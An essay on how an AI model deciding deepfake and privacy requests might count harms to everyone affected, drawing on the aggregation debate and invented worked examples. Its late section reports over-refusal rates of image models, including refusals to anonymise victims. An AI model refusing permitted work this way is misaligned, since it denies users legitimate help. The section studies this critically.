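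| Hawkins and colleagues | Models and downloads | Almost 35,000 and almost 15 million | Not counted | Not counted |
| Manhattan district attorney | People whose photos were used | About 1,200 | Not counted | Not counted |

The number of people depicted equals the number of images times the average number of people in each, divided by the average number of images in which each person appears. If 3 million images each show one woman, they depict 600,000 women if the average woman appears in five images, but 60,000 if she appears in 50. Nobody has published a reliable average number of images per person for Grok, and it would be hard to guess, because a few celebrities probably appeared thousands of times and many private women only once.

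For face swaps, an investigator would need to do the calculation twice, once for faces and once for bodies. The averages could be very different if many makers use the same performer's scenes. Someone who counted only faces might report a thousand victims and miss a performer whose body appears in half of the videos.

A researcher could get a direct count by using face recognition to group pictures of the same woman, and software like Takedown Piracy's to group recordings of the same performer. Both methods intrude on the people they count. Face recognition would mean processing the biometric data of thousands of women without their consent, when they had already lost control of their pictures. Grouping pictures without attaching names would reduce the intrusion, and the count would still distinguish one woman with 50 fakes from 50 women with one each.

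## Whether harms to different people can be added up

Even an exact count of the people in a set of deepfakes would not settle whether the harms to them can be added up. Suppose one video devastates a single woman and another mildly upsets a thousand strangers. To judge which is worse, we have to decide whether a thousand small harms can outweigh one large one. Philosophers use the term "aggregation" for adding harms to different people into one total that can outweigh something else, and they have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly using examples from medicine and rescue. A company whose model weighs how many people a harm affects, as Anthropic's does, has to assume an answer to this question.

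### Taurek's case against a total

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for. David's death would be worse for David, and if he owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. None of the five would lose more than one life. If Taurek had no special tie to any of the six, he would flip a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same if fifty people needed the drug instead of five.

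John Taurek thinks that adding up different people's losses treats people like valuable objects. If a fire threatened six equally precious objects, he would save the five in one room rather than the one in another, because the five together would be worth five times as much to him. But a person's loss matters to him because of what it means to that person, so he compares losses one at a time. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he writes, since minor headaches in any number of people don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

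On Taurek's view, the woman at the office, the performer and the sister each have a complaint about the man's video, but their complaints do not add up to a larger one.

### Why Parfit and Norcross add

Derek Parfit replied a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), starting with pains in a single life. Someone could sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine because the headaches would involve more total suffering, even though he would never feel them all at once. Parfit argues that anyone who understands that total also understands the total when the headaches belong to fifty different people. The writer C. S. Lewis had claimed that a second person's toothache adds no pain to the first person's, because nobody feels both. By that reasoning, pains at different times would not add up either, and a year of toothache would be no worse than its worst moment.

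Parfit also answers the point about David's drug. People may give some priority to their own lives, he argues, but it does not follow that a stranger may give David's life the same priority. Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," so a stranger who cares equally about all six should save the five.

In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. He argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than an innocent person's early death. He starts with the claim that one death is less bad than a very large number of severe mutilations. Those are less bad than an even larger number of some lesser injury, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each comparison holds, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then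 one death is less bad than enough headaches.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a step in the argument for it. They could insist that one death is worse than the mutilation of every other person alive, which is hard to believe. They could also deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which Norcross thinks is even harder to accept. He adds that most people already accept something similar about roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save American lives, and the main benefit of a higher limit is convenience, yet few people think the government must impose the lower one.

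Parfit's reply is convincing up to a point, since there does seem to be more suffering when more people suffer. But a larger total does not automatically decide what anyone should do. Parfit allows for this, suggesting that someone could think a million small harms are the worse outcome and still believe that the person facing one great harm has the more urgent claim.

### Adding only claims of similar strength

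Many philosophers want to add some harms but not others, a position usually called limited or partial aggregation. Mann (2026) describes it as a middle ground on which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength to be "relevant".

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) gives the best-known version. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The person deciding adds up the relevant claims on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

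Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, tests whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one by asking whether the person with the weaker claim may save himself instead of a stranger with the stronger claim. Someone may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia rather than save a dying stranger, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a life. In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% agreed that enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, could outweigh a death. Another 31.2% would always save the life, and only 4.1% thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh it. The result shows that the view appeals to people who think about such questions, not that it is true, since most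 respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list.

Frances Kamm, who developed an earlier version, rejects that test. In *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2015), a reply to Voorhoeve and other critics, she points out that nobody has a duty to give up several fingers to save a stranger's life, but an official who allocates scarce resources should still not value those fingers as highly as their owner does.

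In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm argues that small losses to many people should not add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Suppose people would give up half a year out of ten years of life to avoid a damaged ankle. Simple addition then implies that doctors should repair 21 ankles, for a total gain of ten and a half years, rather than give one dying person ten more years of life. Kamm thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong.

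Small claims may not even break ties. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) consider a choice between saving one person and saving another while also curing someone else's sore throat. They argue for flipping a coin, because it would be disrespectful to take away a person's fair chance of living over a sore throat. A moderator with time to remove only one of two equally devastating videos might likewise flip a coin, even if one of them also irritated a viewer.

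Limited aggregation needs a line between relevant and irrelevant harms, and nobody has found an obvious place to draw it. Voorhoeve has also analysed a Dutch advisory council's proposal for health spending, under which many moderate harms could take priority over saving a life. The council suggested treating a condition as minor if the patient lost less than a tenth of a healthy year to it annually. That threshold is convenient, but a twentieth would be about as easy to defend.

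These theories also do not fully fit an AI model's decisions. Voorhoeve limits his account to natural harms that are certain to happen unless someone prevents them, whereas the harms from a deepfake are uncertain and caused by people. In *Partial Aggregation*, the programme of a philosophy workshop, Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025) list risk among the problems theorists have only begun to explore. They also treat the consistency of the middle position as an open question.

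### When one missing consent is enough

Someone who believes in rights may not need to add up the harms. Norcross explains that a person can agree that the world would be better with one innocent person dead and a vast number of headaches gone, and still hold that killing that person is wrong. If Benn is right that making pornography from someone's image requires that person's consent, then the performer has such a right, and the man would need her permission however many people had something at stake.

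Even Taurek accepts rights like this. He thinks the five strangers would be murderers if they killed David to take his drug, even though they need it to survive. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, gives a related reason for putting some people's claims first. He argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because serious injuries stop people from leading the lives they choose. He is writing about physical harm, but losing control of one's sexual image also interferes with choices about one's own life.

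Rights without exceptions have implausible results in emergencies. Norcross describes a bomb that will kill everyone on Earth unless a sharpshooter kills one innocent man. The man will die either way, and hardly anyone would forbid the shot. This objection has little force against refusing to make a private sexual video, since making it saves nobody. A rights view must also specify which uses of a person's image need consent. Requiring it for every use would rule out holiday photographs with strangers in the background. Requiring it only for sexual uses avoids that problem.

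### A face swap in numbers

These views often lead to the same decision. A numerical example shows when they come apart. Expected harm is the sum, over everyone an output could affect, of the probability that it harms them multiplied by how severe the harm would be:

Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the output harms the first person and s₁ is the severity of that harm, and so on for all n people. The formula assumes that different people's harms can be compared on one scale. Parfit thinks such comparisons make sense but are always rough.

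The numbers below are invented. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and the model refuses if the expected harm is above 60. This threshold represents the loss a refusal would normally cause the user and other people. The man asks for his video of the woman at the office.

| Who could be harmed | Probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face donor | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Body donor | 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
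| 1,000 viewers | 0.01 each | 5 each | 50 in total |
| Everyone | | | 164 |

The total and the face donor's 90 are both far above the threshold, so a model that did not count harm to the body donors would make the same decision.

Now suppose the woman asks for the video herself and the model has good evidence of her identity. She has accepted the risk to herself, so the policy sets her figure to zero, leaving 74.

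| View | Face donor has not consented | Face donor has consented |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 164, refuse | 74, refuse |
| Limited aggregation, if the viewers drop out | 114, refuse | 24, allow |
| No adding, largest individual figure only | 90, refuse | 24, allow |
| Rights view | Refuse, neither woman has consented | Refuse, the body donor has not consented |

If limited aggregation counts only claims at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one, it excludes the viewers' claims, because a viewer's possible harm of 5 is a twelfth of the performer's 60.

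A fuller count therefore changes the decision mainly when the most visible person has consented or is not real. A reverse swap, which uses an invented face, also leaves an expected harm of 74. The count can matter in one other case, when the most visible person's expected harm falls just short of the threshold of 60. If the face donor's probability of harm were 0.5, her expected harm would be 50, and adding the performer's 24 would take the total past the threshold.

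Full aggregation and the rights view both lead to a refusal when the woman has consented, but for different reasons. The performer adds 24 to the total and each viewer adds 0.05, so the total passes 60 only with more than 720 viewers. Full aggregation therefore protects the performer only if the video is popular. That seems wrong, because Jennifer's complaint about becoming part of someone else's abuse would have been the same with one viewer. The rights view gives a better reason for refusing. If the model generates a body instead, the performer's 24 drops out, the total falls to 50, and every view in the table allows the video.

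Limited aggregation also faces what Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, calls the anchoring problem. The theory measures each claim against a stronger one, but it is unclear which. It could be the strongest claim held by anybody, which in the example is the performer's, or the strongest claim on the opposing side. The performer and the viewers would all be better off if the model refused, so the claim opposing theirs is the woman's wish to have the video. If that is worth 20, a viewer's 5 is a quarter of it, so the viewers count after all and the model refuses.

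Both options can give strange results. Suppose 1,500 viewers are at risk and the video has no body donor. The viewers' total is 75, so the model refuses. If a performer's body is then added and the policy measures everyone against her, the viewers no longer count, the total falls to her 24, and the model allows the video. Harming one more person would have made the video easier to get. Measuring claims against the opposing side avoids that result, but Tomlin shows that it has a different flaw. If ten people with the same mild impairment are added to each of two competing groups, the ten may count in one group but not in the other.

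### Counting the same harm twice

Parfit's rule that each person counts for one is easy to break by accident when someone belongs to more than one group, as O'Shea's aunt did. If an assessor gives the sister 30 points as a relative and another 30 as an unwilling viewer, both for the same shock, her total of 60 is twice what it should be. Listing the people first, and then everything that might happen to each of them, is safer. If the sister loses sleep and also has to pay for therapy, those are separate losses and both belong in her total.

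A harm can also be counted twice, once as a cause and again as an effect. The woman's severity of 100 already includes the damage to her reputation when strangers believe the video, so the viewers' 5 points should cover only harm to the viewers themselves, such as distress or lost money. Otherwise the same false belief adds to both rows.

Repeated requests cause the opposite confusion. Suppose 500 men ask for face swaps that use the same popular performer. Scoring the harm to her at 60 each time gives a total of 30,000, although the harm to one person cannot score more than 100. Strictly, each request should count only for the harm it adds. But after the first few hundred videos, one more may make no noticeable difference to her, so a model that considered each new request alone might put the added harm at zero.

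### Many imperceptible harms

Parfit later devised a case that shows why it is a mistake to count a harm as zero because it is too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button once. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but together the presses leave all the victims in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that nobody felt any worse because of him, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did anything wrong. Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

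An effect can also be real without being noticeable. Norcross discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man wearing a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he earns $10,000 for every step up, so he always has a reason to continue. At 1,000, he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross points out that the man is screaming at 1,000 but not at 0, so at least some of the steps must have made him worse off.

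The performer in 500 videos may suffer a great deal even though each maker adds little, like a torture victim whose many torturers each add a little pain. Even someone who accepts only limited aggregation should count her total suffering, because the small contributions all fall on one person and her claim is strong. The company's refusal policy governs all 500 requests, so the company should consider the combined effect of all 500 videos on her.

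When each person's harm is tiny, the total depends on a figure nobody could measure. Suppose a policy assigns each of a million training contributors an expected harm of 0.0001 from every sexual output. Together they add 100 points, which is enough to refuse even a picture of an invented couple who look like nobody, so the policy bans all sexual images. If the figure were 0.00001, they would add only 10 points and the policy would ban hardly any.

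Parfit mentions a common assumption that pain below some threshold has no moral significance, in which case no number of such pains would matter. Kamm would completely cure one patient's disability rather than improve the same disability barely perceptibly in each of a great many others. But this case may not require either view. One contributor's images probably made no visible difference to the picture, so her expected harm from it is close to zero, whatever complaint she has about the training.

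### Known and unknown victims

The colleague whose photograph the man uploads is what philosophers call an identified victim, because the model receives a picture of that particular person. A viewer who loses money to a scam is a statistical victim, one of a group in which somebody will probably be hurt, although nobody knows who.

Norcross argues that the difference between known and unknown victims has no moral importance in itself. He imagines two laws. One orders the execution of Fred and Barney, whose names officials have just drawn at random from the electoral roll. The other orders officials to draw two names the day after the law passes and execute those people. The second law is not made any better by the fact that its victims are still unknown. He accepts that knowing who the victims are affects how people feel. People donate generously when television shows one child who needs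 an operation, while a disaster that threatens thousands of children may attract less money.

A company's staff could easily make the same mistake by protecting a woman whose photograph they can see and overlooking people whom a fake might defraud. The performer is an awkward case because nobody may know her name. But she is a particular person whose recording the man has uploaded, and she faces a 0.4 chance of serious harm, so treating her as a statistic would understate her claim.

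Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts from the judgement that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. On average, five of the five million would die. Full aggregation, which adds up all harms, supports this judgement by multiplication. The judgement is harder to support under limited aggregation, which adds up smaller harms only when each is close enough in size to the larger harm they are weighed against.

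Suppose each of the 1,000 viewers has a 0.00125 chance of losing their savings, with a severity of 40, instead of a 0.01 chance of mild distress. Each viewer's expected harm is still 0.05, for a total of 50. If the policy compares expected harms, each viewer's claim is tiny beside the performer's 24 and is not counted. If it compares how bad the harms would be if they occurred, the viewers' severity of 40 is clearly relevant to the performer's 60, so the viewers count and the total of 74 leads to a refusal.

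It seems better to compare how bad the harm would be, at least for a policy that covers many requests. On average, slightly more than one viewer per video would lose their savings, and being unable to name that person in advance would not make their loss any smaller. Kamm allows people to take small risks for small benefits, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. But the person taking the aspirin chooses the risk and gets the relief, while a fan who meets a fake Tanya Tate has not agreed to the lie or the risk.

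An expected total also doesn't show whether harms would occur together. The viewers' original probability of 0.01 might come from a 10% chance that somebody posts the video and a 10% chance that it then upsets any given viewer. There would then be a 90% chance that it upsets nobody and a 10% chance that it upsets about 100 people, for a total harm of about 500. The expected total is 50 whether or not the harms are linked in this way. A company that especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes would also need to consider the possible total of 500.

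### People who would benefit

In Voorhoeve's view, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, including people whom an output would help. Some of the people helped, like the performer, are absent from the conversation. If a policy counts only absent people who might be hurt, each additional person counted can only make refusal more likely, and a thorough enough assessor would refuse almost everything.

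Suppose a film-maker working on the documentary about persecuted LGBT people in Russia asks a model to disguise five witnesses who have agreed to this. The assessor puts the expected harm to misled or distressed viewers at 70, above the threshold of 60. But the disguise also removes a 0.2 chance that someone will attack each witness, with a severity of 100, so the expected benefit to the five witnesses is 100. A threshold based on the benefit normally lost through a refusal is too low for this request, so the assessor has to count the witnesses separately.

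Counting benefits creates a serious problem for full aggregation. Suppose each of the 1,000 people who watch the man's video gets enjoyment worth 0.2 on the same scale. Their total benefit is 200, which exceeds the total harm of 164. Full aggregation would then favour making the video without the woman's consent, and a larger audience would strengthen the case because each viewer's benefit of 0.2 exceeds their expected harm of 0.05. Limited aggregation avoids this result because a benefit of 0.2 is too small to be weighed against a harm of 100. The rights view avoids it because other people's enjoyment cannot replace the woman's consent.

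A full aggregator's best reply is that only the extra enjoyment counts. Most of these viewers could watch something else they would like nearly as much, made by people who agreed to appear in it. If the man's video adds only 0.01 to each viewer's enjoyment, the total benefit falls to 10. This reply is probably correct for most audiences, but it makes the woman's protection depend on how easily viewers can find a substitute.

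The same test of what an output adds is useful when the woman asks for a video of herself. A harm assessment should include her interest in getting what she asked for. But she would lose very little if the model generated the other body, so her interest is almost no reason to use the performer's.

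## Deciding a request person by person

A company that writes a refusal policy has to settle questions on which lawyers and philosophers still disagree. The procedure below is one way to do it. It combines ideas from Benn's account of consent, data protection law, the Menlo procedure for computer research and the debate about adding up harms. No company, regulator or professional body has adopted it.

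### Five steps

The assessor may be a policy writer planning for a type of request or the model answering a particular request. Both follow these steps in order.

1. List everyone the output could affect by role: the user, face donors, body donors, people described in words, relatives, viewers and anyone who would benefit. A person with two roles goes on the list once.
2. For each person whose image or private information the output would use, note whether they have agreed, refused or said nothing, and who says so. One person's agreement never covers another.
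3. Estimate how badly the output could hurt each person, how probable that is, and how many others are in the same position. Estimate too how much the output adds to what the user could already do.
4. Look for a version of the output that takes somebody out of harm's way, for instance by inventing a body or leaving out a detail.
5. Comply, narrow the request to the safer version, label the output, or refuse.

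Training contributors are not on the list because their complaint is against the developer and is the same for every output.

The second step needs a rule for when missing consent is enough to refuse a request. For realistic sexual images, this procedure follows the rights view, so everyone recognisable in the output and everyone whose recorded body it reuses must have agreed. For most other uses, such as brightening a group photograph, the procedure borrows a rule from medical research, which allows consent to be waived if the risk is minimal, nobody's rights are overridden, and asking everyone is impracticable. Satire and memoir need a further exception, since hardly any politician would agree to be mocked. In those cases, the assessor weighs the harm against the value of the work.

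How many people an output will reach is mostly guesswork. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that a model running inside another company's software cannot observe what an end user does with its answers. A policy writer can at least consider everyone likely to send the same request.

In the last step, the assessor refuses the request if someone's missing consent is decisive and no version of the output leaves that person out, or if the remaining harm outweighs the benefits. The assessor weighs them using limited aggregation and compares how bad each harm would be if it happened. Someone who accepts full aggregation could keep the first four steps and weigh the harms and benefits differently in the last.

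Labels help only when the harm depends on viewers believing a fake is real. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) argue that political deepfakes and cloned voices cause harm this way, but not sexual images, whose makers often mark them as fake already. They cite a study of public attitudes in which calling a pornographic deepfake fictional did not make people think it less wrong.

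Narrowing a request risks giving the user something they did not ask for. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *OVERT* that rewriting harmless prompts so that image models would stop refusing them often changed the prompts' meaning. The model should therefore tell the user what it would change and let them decide whether the result is still worth having.

### Six requests

A woman uploads a selfie and a clip she bought from an adult website, and asks for her own face on the performer's body. The performer has agreed only to let buyers watch the clip. If the scene has a second performer, his face stays in the picture, so he would appear to be having sex with a customer he has never met, and anyone who knows him could recognise him. An assessor who looked only for replaced faces would miss him. The model can offer to invent both the body and the partner, but it should make that version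 only if the company allows sexual material and has good evidence that the selfie shows the user.

The second user uploads nothing and asks for a nude picture of a named actress. She has not agreed, and her claim is just as strong when the body is invented, so the model should refuse. It could offer a picture of an invented woman who does not resemble her, again if the company allows erotica.

In the third request, a photograph shows five colleagues at an office party. The user wants a realistic video of all five staggering drunk, and says the woman in the middle has agreed. The video could get someone into trouble at work. If each of the other four independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four would agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Colleagues' answers may well be correlated, which would raise the figure, but the user doesn't claim to have asked them. The model can animate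 the woman who agreed, if it accepts the user's word about her, and replace the others with invented people.

A satirist asks for a realistic video in which the prime minister announces that a vending machine will replace parliament. The prime minister's consent is unnecessary, so the model should consider the viewers. If a million people watch and 2% believe it, 20,000 people are briefly misled, but hardly any of them lose anything. However, the script also has the prime minister say that voting has moved to Friday, which could cause some of those 20,000 to miss an election. The model should drop the false date and put a label in the picture itself, because a caption beside the video disappears when somebody copies the file.

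The fifth user is writing a memoir and wants help with a chapter about his father's drinking. His draft also mentions an abortion that his sister had at 17 and has told almost nobody about. Both relatives are alive. The drinking shaped his childhood, so he can describe it even if his father hates the book. The abortion is much less his story. Changing his sister's name would hide her identity from strangers but not from people who know the family. The model should help with the chapter, point out once that his sister could be recognisable, and suggest leaving the passage out or showing it to her first. He then decides. If he asked for an invented scene in which his father beats a neighbour, to be presented as fact, the model could write it only if the text made clear that the scene was imagined.

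Finally, a choir secretary uploads the names, phone numbers and birth dates of 400 members and asks for a spreadsheet sorted by voice. This resembles OpenAI's alumni directory, and the model should comply. Even if the spreadsheet gave each member a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scam call with a severity of 10, the expected harm would be 400 × 0.001 × 10 = 4, far below the threshold of 60 in the earlier example. The model might suggest dropping the birth dates if nobody needs them. If the secretary then asks for a column guessing each member's religion from their surname, the model should refuse to add it, because it would create new sensitive information about 400 people.

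| Request | Answer after considering each person | Answer after considering only the most visible person |
|---|---|---|
| User's face on a commercial clip | Narrow, with proof of identity | Comply, because the user agrees |
| Named actress, generated body | Refuse | Refuse |
| Group photograph | Narrow to the woman who agreed | Comply, because she agreed |
| Political parody | Label, and remove the false date | Refuse for lack of consent, or comply because the target is a public figure |
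| Memoir | Comply, and mention the sister's privacy | Comply, without mentioning the sister |
| Contact list | Comply, but refuse the religion column | Comply with both, because nobody stands out |

The two policies agree completely only about the actress. For the other five requests, the longer list mostly changes part of the output, and for the parody it can lead to a more permissive answer than a rule requiring the politician's consent. The exception is the user who cannot prove that the selfie is hers. She gets a refusal, whereas the simpler policy would have given her the video. Six invented requests cannot show how often each result would occur in practice.

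### Likeness permissions and whom they leave out

Some companies have built tools that let people grant or withhold permission to use their likeness. The best known was in Sora, OpenAI's video app. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could record their face and voice, choose who could put them in videos and withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see every video that included them, including other users' unpublished drafts.

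9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reports that people at first had almost no control over what permitted users did with their likeness. OpenAI later added limits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes an optional stricter setting, available by March 2026, that restricted embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance. This was an improvement, since somebody may be happy to appear in a friend's videos without agreeing to every video the friend can think of.

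OpenAI also let users upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. For the office party, one person's statement would have covered all five colleagues, without any of them having to confirm it. OpenAI applied stricter limits to videos made from these photographs than to those made with a recorded likeness, which makes sense because the evidence of consent is weaker.

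Sora is no longer available. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version for outside developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and was short of computing power, so the closure is not evidence that the permissions failed. In October the model seemed likely to return in another form. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarises a report that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes tools for film producers, though they had not agreed terms.

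Google has a similar tool. The account owner must be an adult and record their own face and voice, with no other faces in the background, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. Since late October, users have been able to share their likeness with friends and make group pictures and videos (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Google makes Gemini’s AI avatars social*). In November, Google also made avatars free for personal accounts in its video editor, where they can show only the account holder (McNeal, 2026, *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*). Deleting an avatar prevents new videos of it, but published ones remain.

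YouTube's tool works later, when someone uploads a finished video. The software searches new uploads for the faces of enrolled people and can now block matches (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). YouTube plans to extend it to voices, according to Stout in *Made on YouTube 2026*.

These tools give a company much information about people who have enrolled and very little about anyone else. The dead cannot enrol, and Scripps News reports that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after family estates and an actors' union protested. Relatives and deceived viewers do not appear in the video, so they have no likeness to give permission for.

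Performers could enrol and still get no protection, because the tools recognise a face or a voice and a face swap removes the performer's face. An AI company could partly fill this gap by comparing uploaded clips with a database of performers' recordings, using the kind of matching Takedown Piracy already does. Performers could state in the database which new uses they allow, if any. The model would then have some evidence about the clip in the first request before generating anything. The check would still miss performers who had not registered.

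### When the model cannot verify consent

Most people will never record an avatar, and a typed statement that a friend has agreed proves very little. The model then has to decide how much to risk on the user's word. Let q be the proportion of such statements that are true, b the benefit to an honest user and h the harm to a person who never agreed. Leaving aside what dishonest users gain, accepting the statement does more good than harm on average when

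q × b > (1 − q) × h

If nine statements in ten are true, the model should accept them when the harm is less than nine times the benefit. Adding a silly hat to a friend's photograph easily meets this test. A video of the friend drunk at work, with a benefit of 5 and a harm of 60, fails it because the expected benefit (0.9 × 5 = 4.5) is less than the expected harm (0.1 × 60 = 6). With those figures, the model should not animate even the woman in the middle of the party photograph until she confirms her consent herself.

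Nobody seems to have measured q, and it would probably fall if dishonest users learned which sentence got them the result. The procedure does not use this calculation for sexual images, for which the second step requires actual consent.

Consent is hard to verify, which is a good reason to prefer versions that need less of it. If the model invents the body, it does not have to find the performer in a purchased clip. Avatars also make consent easier to verify for faces, since a live recording is better evidence than an uploaded photograph, and a friend who shares an avatar has personally given some permission. But avatars require people to give a technology company a recording of their face and voice. Someone may reasonably refuse, and the procedure would then deny their friends some harmless videos.

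### Needless refusals

A longer list of possible victims gives a cautious model more reasons to refuse. Refusal of harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, is already common.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements for photo editing in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe images with the same nine instructions. The images covered 11 categories, such as violence and political content. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, three would obscure or anonymise something, and three had a harmful purpose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 14.0% of the requests that the researchers thought a system should accept, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 11.5%.

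Those averages combine two different problems. Neutral edits to safe images failed 10.6% of the time with Gemini and 6.8% with GPT. Requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe image failed about 20% of the time with both. A journalist who wants to blur the victims' faces in a photograph of an attack could therefore be refused about one time in five, which would protect nobody and leave the victims exposed.

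The safe images were also harder than ordinary ones because many had themes close to risky ones. On 200 everyday pictures, Gemini's failure rate fell to 3.6%. Even that would mean 36,000 failures in a million harmless edits.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing image safety, marks prompts as risky for requesting caricatures or parodies of political leaders, or even official portraits of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. A model trained to refuse everything in the collection would refuse satire such as the vending-machine video along with the dangerous material.

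The best evidence for the objection comes from an older study by Cheng and colleagues, who wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that looked risky and tested image models on 1,800 of them. They found a rank correlation of 0.898 between how safely the models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Imagen 3 refused 36% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy. DALL-E 3 refused 88% of them on the ChatGPT website but only 7.5% through the developer interface. The researchers deliberately kept prompts that another model tended to refuse, so these rates are higher than people would see in everyday use.

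The gap between the two versions of DALL-E 3 suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the filters around a model. These filters often seem to react to words or topics. Yang and colleagues found that GPT refused every use of one harmful instruction and allowed a third of the uses of another, although moderation software had given the two texts the same risk score. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of prompts in a test of stereotypes, including 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return one for 0.3% of prompts in the same categories. Nano Banana 2 refused the prompt "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" three times, although the prompt mentions no individual.

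Listing the particular people a picture would hurt could reduce refusals like these, because an assessor who cannot identify any has little reason to block the picture. But nobody appears to have tested a person-by-person policy against a simpler one. A fair test would include harmless group photographs, satire and news pictures, and would report both the needless refusals and the missed victims under each policy. If the longer list made models refuse many more harmless requests without protecting many more people, the company should shorten it.

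### Users who go elsewhere

The man who wants a sexual video of his colleague can look for another tool when a mainstream model refuses. Ding and Suresh point out that many proposed safeguards suit large companies' models but do not reach independent software built specifically for abuse. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Many participants knew about the regulations but were not worried about them.

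Refusals by mainstream models will therefore not stop the most determined users, but they can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. If 900 of 1,000 refused users succeed elsewhere, there are still 100 fewer videos. The true proportion is unknown. Specialised tools had existed for years before the surge of sexualised pictures from Grok, which suggests that convenience matters, but nobody knows how many of those pictures the same users would have made anyway.

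Medeiros and colleagues also found that people who taught others were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which forum members became creators. This is a correlation, and some commercial services require hardly any skill, but it suggests that many newcomers relied on help and that switching tools takes some effort. The researchers also conclude from a large hosting service's policy on real people's likenesses that companies outside the major AI laboratories can act effectively too.

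The objection is much stronger when the harm is small and the substitute is ordinary. Refusing to sort the choir's list would protect nobody, since a spreadsheet program can do it in seconds. The third step therefore includes how much the output adds. For sexual images, substitutes matter less, because a company that makes the video wrongs both women even if another company would have made it.

Refusal can also send an honest user to a worse tool. The woman with the selfie might turn to a service that puts her face on the purchased clip with no questions about the people in it. If the first AI model offers her an invented body and partner instead, she has less reason to leave, and the two performers don't appear in her video.
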